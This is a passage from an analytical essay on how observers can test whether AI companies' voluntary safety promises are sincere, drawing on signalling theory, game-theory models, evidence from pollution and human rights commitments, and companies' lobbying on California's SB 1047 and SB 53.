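As the earlier signing example showed, a promise reveals little about motive until keeping it requires a sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem, which is how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. It distinguishes *sunk costs*, which a state bears whatever it does later, from measures that *tie its hands*, which penalise it only if it breaks its word. It concludes that sunk costs would work badly here, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from being trusted, so it would willingly bear the same costs and attack later. For similar reasons, a company that plans to release a dangerous model might spend heavily on safety conferences. Turning down a sale because a specific promise forbids it is better evidence of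 principle.

A principled company may still break an expensive promise, perhaps because it discovers that the promise was a mistake or that keeping it would put the company out of business. How it breaks the promise can help observers tell it from a safety-washer. A principled company is more likely to announce the change beforehand, explain what it has learned and offer another protection against the same danger, whereas a safety-washer is more likely to reinterpret the wording after a customer asks for something the promise forbids. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises using their public actions. Researchers who do such scoring could learn more about motive by separately scoring the promises that had become expensive to keep.

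Past sacrifices also become weaker evidence over time. Patell and Guest point out that an actor's intentions are fixed in standard models of signalling, while real intentions change when new people take over or existing leaders gain power. A company's refusal of a contract five years ago, under a different chief executive, is weak evidence of what the company will do next year.

A company may also benefit financially from a sacrifice. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* noted that Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, before a planned share offering with a target valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic. An analyst told the site that investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety, though TheWrap also thought Amodei's concern was real. If that credibility added even 1% to the valuation, it would be worth $20 billion, a hundred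 times the value of the military contract over which Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions. Even a safety-washer may make large sacrifices to keep a reputation worth that much, so outsiders can't infer much about motive from the size of the sacrifice.

### Letting outsiders check

Outside verification of voluntary promises is a useful test because it raises a safety-washer's chance of being caught while leaving a principled actor free to revise its promises. An actor might oppose a law because courts might misread it or legislators might be slow to correct it, but these concerns don't apply to a nonbinding promise. If the actor also refuses to let outsiders check whether it keeps such a promise, it is objecting to being checked, not to the weaknesses of legislation.

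Some refusals to give evaluators access are reasonable, since evaluators might leak trade secrets or customers' data. These risks justify conditions on access, but rarely a complete refusal.

A company can also agree to verification that verifies very little. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same within hours. Both announcements cost little on the day. Their value as evidence depends on terms that an announcement need not include:

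- who chooses the evaluators and who pays them;
- whether they can see internal incident reports and unreleased models;
- whether they can publish bad news without the company's approval;
- whether the company can end the arrangement when it likes.

An evaluator's permission to publish matters most to outsiders. An evaluator who has access to the company but is bound by a confidentiality agreement can warn its managers, but the public learns only what those managers choose to release.

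### Rules that bind competitors too

Companies and governments often say that they would accept a strict rule if their rivals had to obey it too. They argue that a rule binding only one side makes nobody safer. If one country forbids its developers to build a certain kind of system and its rival carries on, the system will exist anyway, the rival will control it, and the first country will have lost influence and business.

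*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how common this argument has become in the United States. OpenAI, for example, warned the government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and security. Abiri finds a comparable attitude in Beijing, so each country can cite the other as a reason to hold back on regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept their security assessments and political content requirements, but the government dropped a plan to license every service in advance.

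Abiri thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows development substantially, and that faster development makes a country more secure. He disputes the first assumption with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a small gap can also support the argument, because if a rival is only a few months behind, a rule that delays development by a few months could erase the whole lead. Abiri also says that the argument survives because it suits companies and politicians. That may be true, but they could still be sincere in making it.

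An observer can test sincerity without settling who is right about the race. Legislators could offer a rule that takes effect only when named competitors are subject to an equivalent one. A company that objects only to being bound alone should accept it. A safety-washer is more likely to find another objection, because the rule would still stop it from doing what it planned.

Rivalry is also a serious objection to some rules, such as a one-sided speed limit on AI that improves itself, but a poor one to others, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A national law binds all domestic competitors at once, so a company need only worry about losing business to foreign ones. And a developer would lose few customers by refusing to help anyone make a biological weapon, even if foreign competitors didn't refuse. In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United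 States and its adversaries along similar lines. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, shared testing before release more difficult, and a speed limit on self-improving AI the hardest.

Antitrust law gives companies an innocent reason to avoid *voluntary* agreements with competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when these would clearly be beneficial. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. A company that declines to join such a pause may therefore be following its lawyers' advice. If so, it should support an antitrust exemption. Constantin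 (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants one from the US government. Antitrust law doesn't give a company a reason to oppose a statute, though, because companies can obey a statute without agreeing anything with one another.

A principled government may still reject a reciprocal treaty if it can't verify its rival's compliance. Patell and Guest explain that a state might have to track large amounts of computing power inside its rival's territory to rule out hidden data centres. The government should then say what evidence of compliance would satisfy it.

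A company gives up nothing by accepting a rule on impossible conditions. If it promises to stop once every Chinese developer has stopped, it can expect never to have to keep its word. The promise becomes more credible if the company names the relevant competitors, says what would count as proof, and supports a law that would take effect automatically once the proof exists. Some companies that would break a promise only to keep up with competitors may sincerely accept such a rule. This is still useful for a legislature to know, because it can rely on those companies under a rule that binds everyone, though not on their promises alone.

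### When actors learn what observers look for

Once companies know which behaviour earns trust, some will adopt it only for that reason. Rosenstock relates this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her example is a British colonial policy of paying for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. If newspapers praised every company that had resident evaluators, more companies would invite them, and some would give the evaluators little to do.

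Small deceptions last longer than large ones. Rosenstock's example of a deception too large to spread is a grocer who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg, which customers soon notice. But sellers can gradually change what they mean by a vaguer unit, such as a bushel. "Independent audit" is also a vague term. A company could start with auditors appointed by somebody else, then choose its own, then limit what they may see, and call it an independent audit at every stage.

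Rosenstock reports that communities find the truth more reliably when they use a variety of methods. Observers of AI companies can do the same by combining tests that a company would have to fake in different ways. They can also look at what a company did before anyone was scoring it, when it had less reason to put on a show. Gaming does the least harm where faking a good result takes about as much effort as earning it. For example, a company might let independent evaluators publish whatever they find purely for the publicity, but the evaluators would still be free to publish.

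### Offers that make actors choose

Legislators can design AI rules that prompt revealing conduct, so observers don't have to wait for it. This would be similar to what economists call *screening*, which means making an offer designed so that people with different hidden characteristics choose different options. For example, an insurer may offer a cheaper policy with a large excess, which attracts customers who don't expect to claim.

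Suppose a government offers companies three options and gives larger rewards for the more demanding ones, perhaps through faster access to public contracts. A company can accept a binding rule for a reward of 10, make a nonbinding promise with outside checks for 8, or make a promise without checks for 4. As in the signing example, keeping the promise costs a principled company 4 and a safety-washer 15, and a company caught in a breach loses 30. Outsiders catch 60% of breaches under the first two options and 10% under the third. Outside checks cost any company 1, and a company that prefers flexibility expects the binding rule's loose definitions to cost it another 7. The table gives the best result each company can expect from each option.

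| Company | Binding rule | Promise with outside checks | Promise without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere supporter of both | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Holder of a principled preference for flexibility | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety-washer | −5 | −8 | 1 |

Each type of company chooses a different option. The promise with outside checks matters most, because without it the company that prefers flexibility would also choose the unchecked promise and look like a safety-washer. Real governments would have to guess all these numbers and could set the rewards badly. If the reward for the binding rule rose to 17, all three companies would choose it and observers would learn nothing about motive. The government might still accept that outcome, because the safety-washer would keep its promise.

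Legislators can also offer a statute that leaves a company's promise nonbinding until a stated trigger, then makes it enforceable. The trigger could be two independent testers obtaining similar results, or a developer breaking its own promise. This suits anyone who objects that a binding rule would come too early. A safety-washer would rather keep the promise nonbinding for good, so it is more likely to reject the offer or ask for a trigger that will never occur. A principled company may refuse if the trigger is vague or if it distrusts the body that would decide when the trigger had been met, but it should be able to propose an alternative. A company can easily fake acceptance when the trigger is years away, because it can still lobby for a delay when the time comes.

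Money can make such a promise harder to abandon. Patell and Guest outline an escrow for states, in which a country deposits assets that it gets back only if it keeps its commitment. A company could deposit money on the same terms. But they warn that the gains from breaking a commitment about very powerful AI might exceed any deposit a government would agree to make.

### Penalties only for those who sign

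A third kind of offer lets each company decide whether to promise anything, but penalises those that break a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested this in a mathematical model of a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money, and skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast in most of the simulations, but it also risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it.

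With a 60% risk of disaster, the model's formulas give a developer these average gains per round:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51 | 1 |
| Skips precautions | 61 | 31 |

In these simulations, when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, a developer gains more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both took them. If the risk is only 20%, two developers that skip precautions gain about 62 each, compared with 51 if both took them, so punishing them for skipping would make both worse off.

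A regulator that knew the risk could punish unsafe conduct only within that range. Han and colleagues assume that nobody knows it early in a technology's life, so they let developers choose whether to commit themselves. The commitment takes effect only if both agree to it. The penalty is a loss of speed, and it applies only to a developer that commits and then skips precautions. Developers can follow five strategies:

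- commit, keep the commitment, and punish a partner that breaks it;
- commit and keep the commitment, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and then skip precautions;
- refuse to commit and openly skip precautions;
- refuse to commit but take precautions anyway.

The researchers simulated 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies were doing well. Developers that kept their commitments took precautions only when their rival committed too. At low risk, open refusal became the most common strategy. In the lower part of the range of risk where interests conflict, developers that kept their commitments and punished violators did best. At higher risks, most developers took precautions without committing to anything.

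The researchers compared voluntary commitments with a system that punishes every unsafe act. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, that system suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low and both developers would have gained from taking it. Voluntary commitments avoided this problem and also made unsafe conduct rarer in much of the range where interests conflict. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers made commitments and then broke them.

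Because a company can refuse openly without a penalty, it has less reason to sign insincerely, so a signature is better evidence of its motives. But the model doesn't show that every refusal is suspect. A promise with legal penalties is a binding rule for whoever signs it, and a company with a principled preference for flexibility might refuse because of the wording. A refusal is more revealing when the company seeks credit for a nonbinding promise, rejects the penalties, and can't name any wording under which it would accept them.

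Two of the model's simplifications matter a great deal for red lines. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would have had no part in the race, and freedom to refuse would be much harder to defend. The model also assumes that a partner or institution can see every breach of a commitment. Without good verification, real companies would have more opportunity to sign commitments and break them.

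### Ranking the tests

Nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere actors pass any of these tests, so their ranking here is a judgement. The table starts with the conduct that is hardest for a safety-washer to imitate. It includes the tests for the three specific reasons (measurement, definitions and regulators' capacity).

| Test | Diagnostic strength | Ease of observation |
|---|---|---|
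| Keeps a specific promise when it becomes costly | High, unless the publicity is worth more than the sacrifice | Low: the occasion may not arise for years |
| Accepts the same binding rule with a workable updating procedure (definitions) | High, if the duties are substantial | Medium: someone must make the offer |
| Admits outside verification of a nonbinding promise | High, if evaluators can publish freely | Medium: announcements are public but the terms may not be |
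| Drops its objection once the missing measurement exists (measurement) | High | Low: the measurement may take years |
| Accepts a rule on condition that competitors are bound too | Medium to high, if the condition can realistically be met | Low: such offers are rare |
| Accepts codification of its own promises | Medium, and higher if the bill adds little to them | High: letters and testimony are often public |
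| Supports mandatory fees and legal powers for the regulator (capacity) | Medium | High: it can state its position in budget and legislative debates |
| Says the same to the public, to legislators and through trade associations | Medium if it contradicts itself, low if it is consistent | Medium: private lobbying is hard to see |
| Wants the same flexibility for rivals | Low to medium, and low for preemption unless the replacement law is known | High: companies often make such requests publicly |

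## How well have such tests worked in other fields?

Most AI companies' promises are only a few years old, so nobody can yet check these tests against the companies' long-term conduct. Researchers have longer records on pollution and human rights. In both fields, companies or governments made public commitments with weak penalties or none, and outsiders later compared those commitments with emissions data or reports of abuse.

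These studies measure conduct, which is only indirect evidence of motive. A factory that joins a clean-air programme and keeps polluting may have joined for show, or it may have meant to improve and run out of money. But if some kinds of joiners follow through more regularly than others, legislators can use that difference to predict conduct.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation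 Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

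Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join the programme, as were large firms and well-known ones. In the main analysis, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They found no evidence that it helped its members.

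A member could still have truthfully told the public that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms began improving faster. Membership was therefore poor evidence of good conduct, though it didn't prove bad faith either. Dirty firms had the most to learn from the programme, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully.

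King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another scholar had judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute had fewer members, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored it. The institute twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can change the rules. The forum gives some support to people who prefer flexible rules,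 but safety-washers would want to avoid the outside pressure and impartial checks that King lists with it.

### Early and late joiners

American electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge with the US Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and hoped it would head off climate legislation. The program ran from 1995 to 2000 and had no penalties. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found no significant difference overall between the emission cuts of participants and nonparticipants. But utilities that joined near the start cut their emissions more than nonparticipants did, while late joiners did not.

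Early joining was not a sign of conviction alone, because the early joiners faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators, and were more visible to the public. They had also invested more in environmental improvements. Late joiners could gain respectability from a programme that earlier members had made respectable. Similarly, Simmons reports that governments copied their neighbours' ratifications of human rights treaties most in regions where outsiders knew little about actual practices.

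The order in which AI companies sign a pledge is easy to observe, so it could be a useful addition to the tests. It would need careful interpretation, because a company founded after the pledge can't sign early, and a company may sign late because it spent time working out whether it could comply.

Governments can also weaken these agreements. In a *negotiated agreement*, companies promise to pollute less and usually expect something in return. In 1995, German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a comparison of the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, found that companies and regulators carried out such agreements where regulators could commit credibly to the objectives. Regulators were less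 credible where power was fragmented and many groups could influence policy. Similarly, an AI company might neglect a promise it made in exchange for lighter regulation if it thinks the government can't deliver, even if it would otherwise have kept it.

### Outside audits and regulators in the background

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions, but an organisation must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with environmental regulations. Their statistical model allowed for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification, though no such model can rule this out completely.

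The contrast with Responsible Care supports giving weight to outside verification, but the two studies measured different things. King and Lenox looked at emissions, while Potoski and Prakash looked at compliance with laws that already applied to every facility. Potoski and Prakash's result shows that an audited voluntary programme can help a binding rule work, but not that it could replace the rule.

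Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

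Surveillance and threats therefore had different effects. A company that promises to reform while a prosecutor is threatening to sue has an obvious reason to promise whatever will end the threat. The same promise is better evidence of a company's intentions if the company volunteers it when nobody has accused it of anything. In both cases, regular inspection makes the promise harder to neglect later. For AI, observers should give less weight to a pledge a company announces in the week after a serious incident than to one it made beforehand.

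### Comparing words with lobbying

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, compares what companies say about climate change with how they try to influence climate policy. Its analysts collect evidence from company websites, replies to government consultations, financial filings and press reports. They score each item from +2, for strong support of climate policy, to −2, for opposition. They score trade associations the same way and factor a company's memberships in them into its overall grade.

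The analysts score general statements separately from positions on particular policies, so readers can see whether a company that praises the Paris Agreement also fights carbon taxes. Observers could score AI companies' speeches and legislative testimony the same way. But the scores measure support for policy, not sincerity, so a company that opposes a carbon tax because it thinks another policy would work better still gets a low score on the tax. The method also misses what lobbyists say in private meetings that leave no public record.

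Another group of researchers measured how vague companies' promises are. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, trained a language model on climate-related text and used it to classify passages in 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020. The companies were members of the MSCI World index of large firms in rich countries. The researchers defined a Cheap Talk Index:

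Cheap Talk Index = unspecific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

A report that makes 40 commitments, 30 of them without specifics, scores 0.75. This measure is narrower than what game theorists call cheap talk, because people can also make precise promises without giving anything up.

The researchers expected three kinds of company to make fewer vague commitments, and were right about only one:

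- Companies that publicly supported a voluntary framework for disclosing climate risks scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher in the main models, which means their commitments were slightly vaguer.
- Companies that announced a science-based emissions target, which a third party would verify, scored about the same as others.
- Companies that a coalition of large investors, Climate Action 100+, had singled out for pressure scored about 0.04 to 0.06 lower.

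Announcing a target that somebody will verify is different from letting outsiders verify conduct, so the second result may count less against outside verification than it seems to.

Bingler and colleagues found no clear relationship between the index and emissions growth over the whole period. From 2017 to 2020, however, total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, grew faster at companies with more cheap talk. Only one of two models showed this for emissions from the companies' own operations and purchased energy. Companies also made vaguer commitments when they had more bad environmental news. These are correlations, and the reports may contain specific promises that the companies later broke. Still, the findings give observers some reason to trust a promise less if it names no quantity or date.

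### Treaties and the problem of who joins

Human rights treaties are binding, but other states seldom enforce them, so ratifying one can require little more of a state than signing a declaration. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared treaty membership with conduct in 166 countries over almost 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation. States that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But after accounting for war, economic development, democracy and other influences, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several that seemed to be associated with worse ones. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

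Hathaway suggested that ratification may relieve the pressure on a government to make expensive reforms. She also cautioned that governments with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, and that observers may simply learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, came to a similar conclusion from data on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. Governments often ratified human rights treaties for show, and some then behaved worse. But states with more ties to international civil society tended to improve, because activists could hold governments to the standards the treaties had made legitimate. The paper calls this a "paradox of empty promises". An insincere promise may therefore still be useful to people who want the signer to keep it.

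These studies and the ones on pollution all have to deal with *selection*, meaning that those who join may already differ from those who don't. Suppose that 60 of 100 states already respect a certain right. A treaty attracts 50 of them and 10 of the other 40, and no state changes its conduct.

| | Respect the right | Violate it | Share respecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 10 | 83% |
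| Non-members | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The treaty seems to work very well, although it has had no effect. If violators had been more eager to join, as the dirtier chemical firms were, the treaty would have seemed to do harm. Comparing each state with its own past would correctly show no change, but that method fails when everyone is improving anyway, as the chemical industry was. Researchers therefore compare the change among members with the change among similar non-members. Even this can mislead if a state joins because a new government has already decided to reform.

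Selection matters less for forecasting a state's conduct than for judging whether the treaty works. In the example, membership is good evidence that a state respects the right, even though the treaty didn't cause that respect. A legislator can use this kind of evidence to decide whom to trust, but not to decide whether a pledge will change companies' behaviour.

Simmons acknowledges the difficulty, since she thinks most governments ratify treaties they are already willing to obey. She still finds that ratification led to better practices on average, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She explains why in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012). Citizens of stable democracies already have most of the rights in a treaty, so they have little reason to organise around it, while citizens of stable autocracies have reason to organise but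 little chance of success. In the countries in between, people can use the treaty to make demands that the government may have to meet.

She also tested whether people hold a government to its word. She asked students, academics and conference participants in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse in interrogations, even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. She told half of them that their country had ratified a treaty against such abuse, which raised the share answering "yes" from 56% to 67% among the Americans and from 37% to 50% among the Colombians. These were unusually well-informed people answering a survey, so the results may overstate how much pressure a real government would face.

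Simmons found that autocratic governments were more likely to ratify towards the end of their time in power, when any burden of compliance would probably fall on somebody else. Observers of AI pledges could look for similar timing as evidence of motive, such as a government signing a declaration whose duties begin after the next election.

### Does anyone reward the signer?

A safety-washer must expect to gain something from its promise. In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2014) tested whether governments gained anything from other countries by ratifying human rights treaties. They looked at the main treaty on civil and political rights, the Convention against Torture, and the optional parts of each that let individuals complain to an international committee. They matched states that ratified with similar ones that didn't, then compared outcomes over the next six years.

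| Possible reward | What they found |
|---|---|
| Foreign aid | No significant increase for any of the four commitments |
| Trade agreements | About 2.5 percentage points more likely after two of the four, with no detectable rise in trade |
| Investment treaties | No significant increase, and less likely after two of the four |
| Praise from the EU | 16 instances in 34,335 press releases |
| Praise from the US State Department | None in its daily briefings from 1991 to 2008 |
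| Less criticism from Amnesty International | No significant change |

The researchers tried 448 versions of the aid analysis, and only 16 supported the idea of a reward, a number that could easily arise by chance. Norwegian and German officials told them that aid didn't depend on ratification. Of the EU press releases, 31 criticised a state for violating a human rights agreement, almost twice as many as praised a state for joining one.

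The study can't show what leaders hoped for when they ratified. Nielsen and Simmons argue that governments would have noticed if the rewards never came, so hoping for them can't explain decades of ratification. They think domestic politics explains it better. A leader may ratify to please voters or placate opponents, and the study did not measure those domestic rewards.

This weakens a charge of safety-washing that relies only on approval from other countries. A critic who says that a government signed an AI declaration for its reputation should be able to say who was impressed and what the government gained. Some of the environmental agreements offered companies a clearer benefit, such as avoiding climate legislation or an energy tax. AI companies have a similar reason to make promises when a legislature is considering a bill, so their position is more like the polluting companies' than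 the ratifying states'.

### The North Sea declarations

By the mid-1970s, the countries around the North Sea had two binding treaties on marine pollution, one on dumping at sea and one on pollution from land, but progress under them was slow. In 1987 the countries' environment ministers adopted a nonbinding declaration in London instead. They promised to cut the nutrients and hazardous substances reaching the sea by around 50% between 1985 and 1995. In 1990 they agreed on a list of 36 substances and raised the target to 70% for dioxins, mercury, cadmium and lead.

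By 1995 most of the countries had roughly halved their phosphorus discharges and made large cuts in many hazardous substances. They missed the target for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. They also stopped burning waste at sea. Even Britain, which had long resisted strict controls, changed its policies on dumping.

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, attribute part of this success to the declarations' nonbinding form. Ministers could agree on ambitious targets quickly, without the caution that lawyers bring to a treaty or the wait for ratification. This is good evidence for a principled preference for flexibility, because the same governments had achieved less with binding treaties on the same sea.

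The declarations differed from a typical safety-washer's pledge, though, because they included percentages, dates and eventually a list of chemicals, and the ministers had to report on their progress at later conferences. Binding laws also followed. The European Community adopted directives on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991, and in 1992 the North Sea states and others signed a new convention to replace the two old treaties. Within about five years, governments that had asked for flexibility had accepted laws codifying much of what they had promised. These laws and the rise in public concern about the sea in the late 1980s make it hard to say how much of the improvement the declarations caused.

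### From emissions and human rights to AI

Several kinds of conduct predicted what actors did later, although each result comes from one or two studies.

| Conduct | Later record | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a programme without penalties | No better than non-members | Signing a summit pledge |
| Joining early | Larger emission cuts than nonparticipants | Signing before most competitors |
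| Passing outside audits | Better compliance with existing law | Letting evaluators examine models and internal practices |
| Promising without an explicit threat | More follow-through | Making a pledge before an incident or lawsuit |
| Having complied in the past | More follow-through | Having kept earlier promises |
| Setting numerical targets with deadlines | Large cuts, but with exceptions | Naming a threshold and what happens when a model reaches it |

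These results fit the earlier ranking fairly well, especially its emphasis on outside verification. They add two tests, timing and specificity, which observers can check easily, though companies could learn to fake both.

Other differences limit what the results can show about AI. A chemical plant emits something every day, so researchers can follow a trend. Many AI red lines forbid rare events, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a reckless company may have the same clean record as a careful one. King and Lenox had about 1,500 firms to compare, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. One unusual company could skew the average, so researchers will learn more from tracking particular promises than from statistics.

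The environmental programmes also operated alongside existing law. American factories had to obey the Clean Air Act, and inspectors visited them, whether or not they joined a programme. Voluntary AI commitments often cover dangers that no law yet addresses, so they may work less well than audited environmental programmes did.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American factories had been required to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without a similar duty to report AI incidents, outsiders would struggle to test voluntary AI commitments in the same way.

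## What do AI companies' records show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written letters about bills and published detailed safety policies, and journalists have obtained some of their private lobbying papers. There is much less evidence about Microsoft and xAI. A company that has said little will have fewer visible failures, so gaps in its record should count neither for it nor against it.

### SB 1047 and the promises behind it

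By the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had made two sets of voluntary promises, at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, would have made parts of those promises enforceable. The table shows which of the bill's requirements came from the promises and which were new.

| Subject | Earlier promises | SB 1047 |
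|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Publish a safety protocol and follow it |
| Testing | Test models before release, with some outside testers | Assess models for critical harms before release |
| Security | Invest in protecting unreleased models from theft | Protect models from theft and misuse |
| Audits | No regular audit | Yearly independent audit |
| Shutdown | Nothing specific | Be able to shut a model down |
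| Legal duty | None | Take reasonable care, with enforcement by the Attorney General |

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Senator Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI shared the aim of developing advanced models safely, but that the models' effects on national security and competitiveness made regulating them a federal matter. He argued that the federal government had the expertise to address biological and nuclear risks, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He accepted a role for states on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

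The argument has some force. A biological attack wouldn't be confined to California, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed the bill. But in the letter, Kwon didn't say which duties OpenAI would accept from Congress. He endorsed three federal bills that, as he described them, would support a federal testing institute, widen access to research resources and promote AI education, without requiring OpenAI to do anything. He also listed the White House promises among existing efforts to address AI's risks, which made voluntary commitments part of his case against a binding version of them.

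Two days later, two former employees who had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that AI developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The bill mainly differed, they said, in requiring companies to show the public that they were keeping their word and imposing consequences if they weren't. They thought Congress had no intention of passing a comparable law. They called the fear of an exodus from California contrived, since the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They concluded that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

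"Largely" is fair for planning, testing and security, but less so for audits, shutdown and legal liability. Their point about location also addresses only part of OpenAI's worry, because Kwon had quoted a warning that companies might not release models in California. Their criticism of the form of the objection is stronger, because OpenAI rejected the whole bill and proposed no text it would accept. OpenAI could answer that no amendment can turn a state law into a federal one. In that case the fair test is whether it would support similar duties in a federal bill, and it took two years to call for them clearly.

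Anthropic, by contrast, told legislators in July 2024 that it would support the bill if they amended it. Among other changes, it wanted the state to focus on punishing companies whose negligence led to a catastrophe and to have less power to enforce safety practices beforehand. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but compared its conduct favourably with OpenAI's and quoted its conclusion that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden".

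A company with a principled preference for flexibility would ask for specific changes to a bill and then accept the result, but a company that wanted to weaken the bill could do the same. Anthropic's requests reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, when a red line on dangerous models is most useful. Still, the amended bill kept duties and penalties that a safety-washer would have preferred to avoid, and Anthropic could have stayed silent while its competitors fought the bill.

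Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it objected that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with them. Meta had not accepted such liability in the White House and Seoul promises, so its objection is weak evidence of safety-washing. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his own company's later models. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, so he may have had other reasons to welcome a law that burdened it.

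### SB 53, a year later

SB 53 was easier for the companies to accept because legislators had dropped the audits and the duty of reasonable care, leaving requirements closer to what the companies had promised. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before the Legislature's final vote, when its support could still affect the outcome.

OpenAI had written to Newsom the month before, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This fits the company's stated dislike of duplicate rules. But such federal agreements are voluntary, so a company could have satisfied a binding state law by making one.

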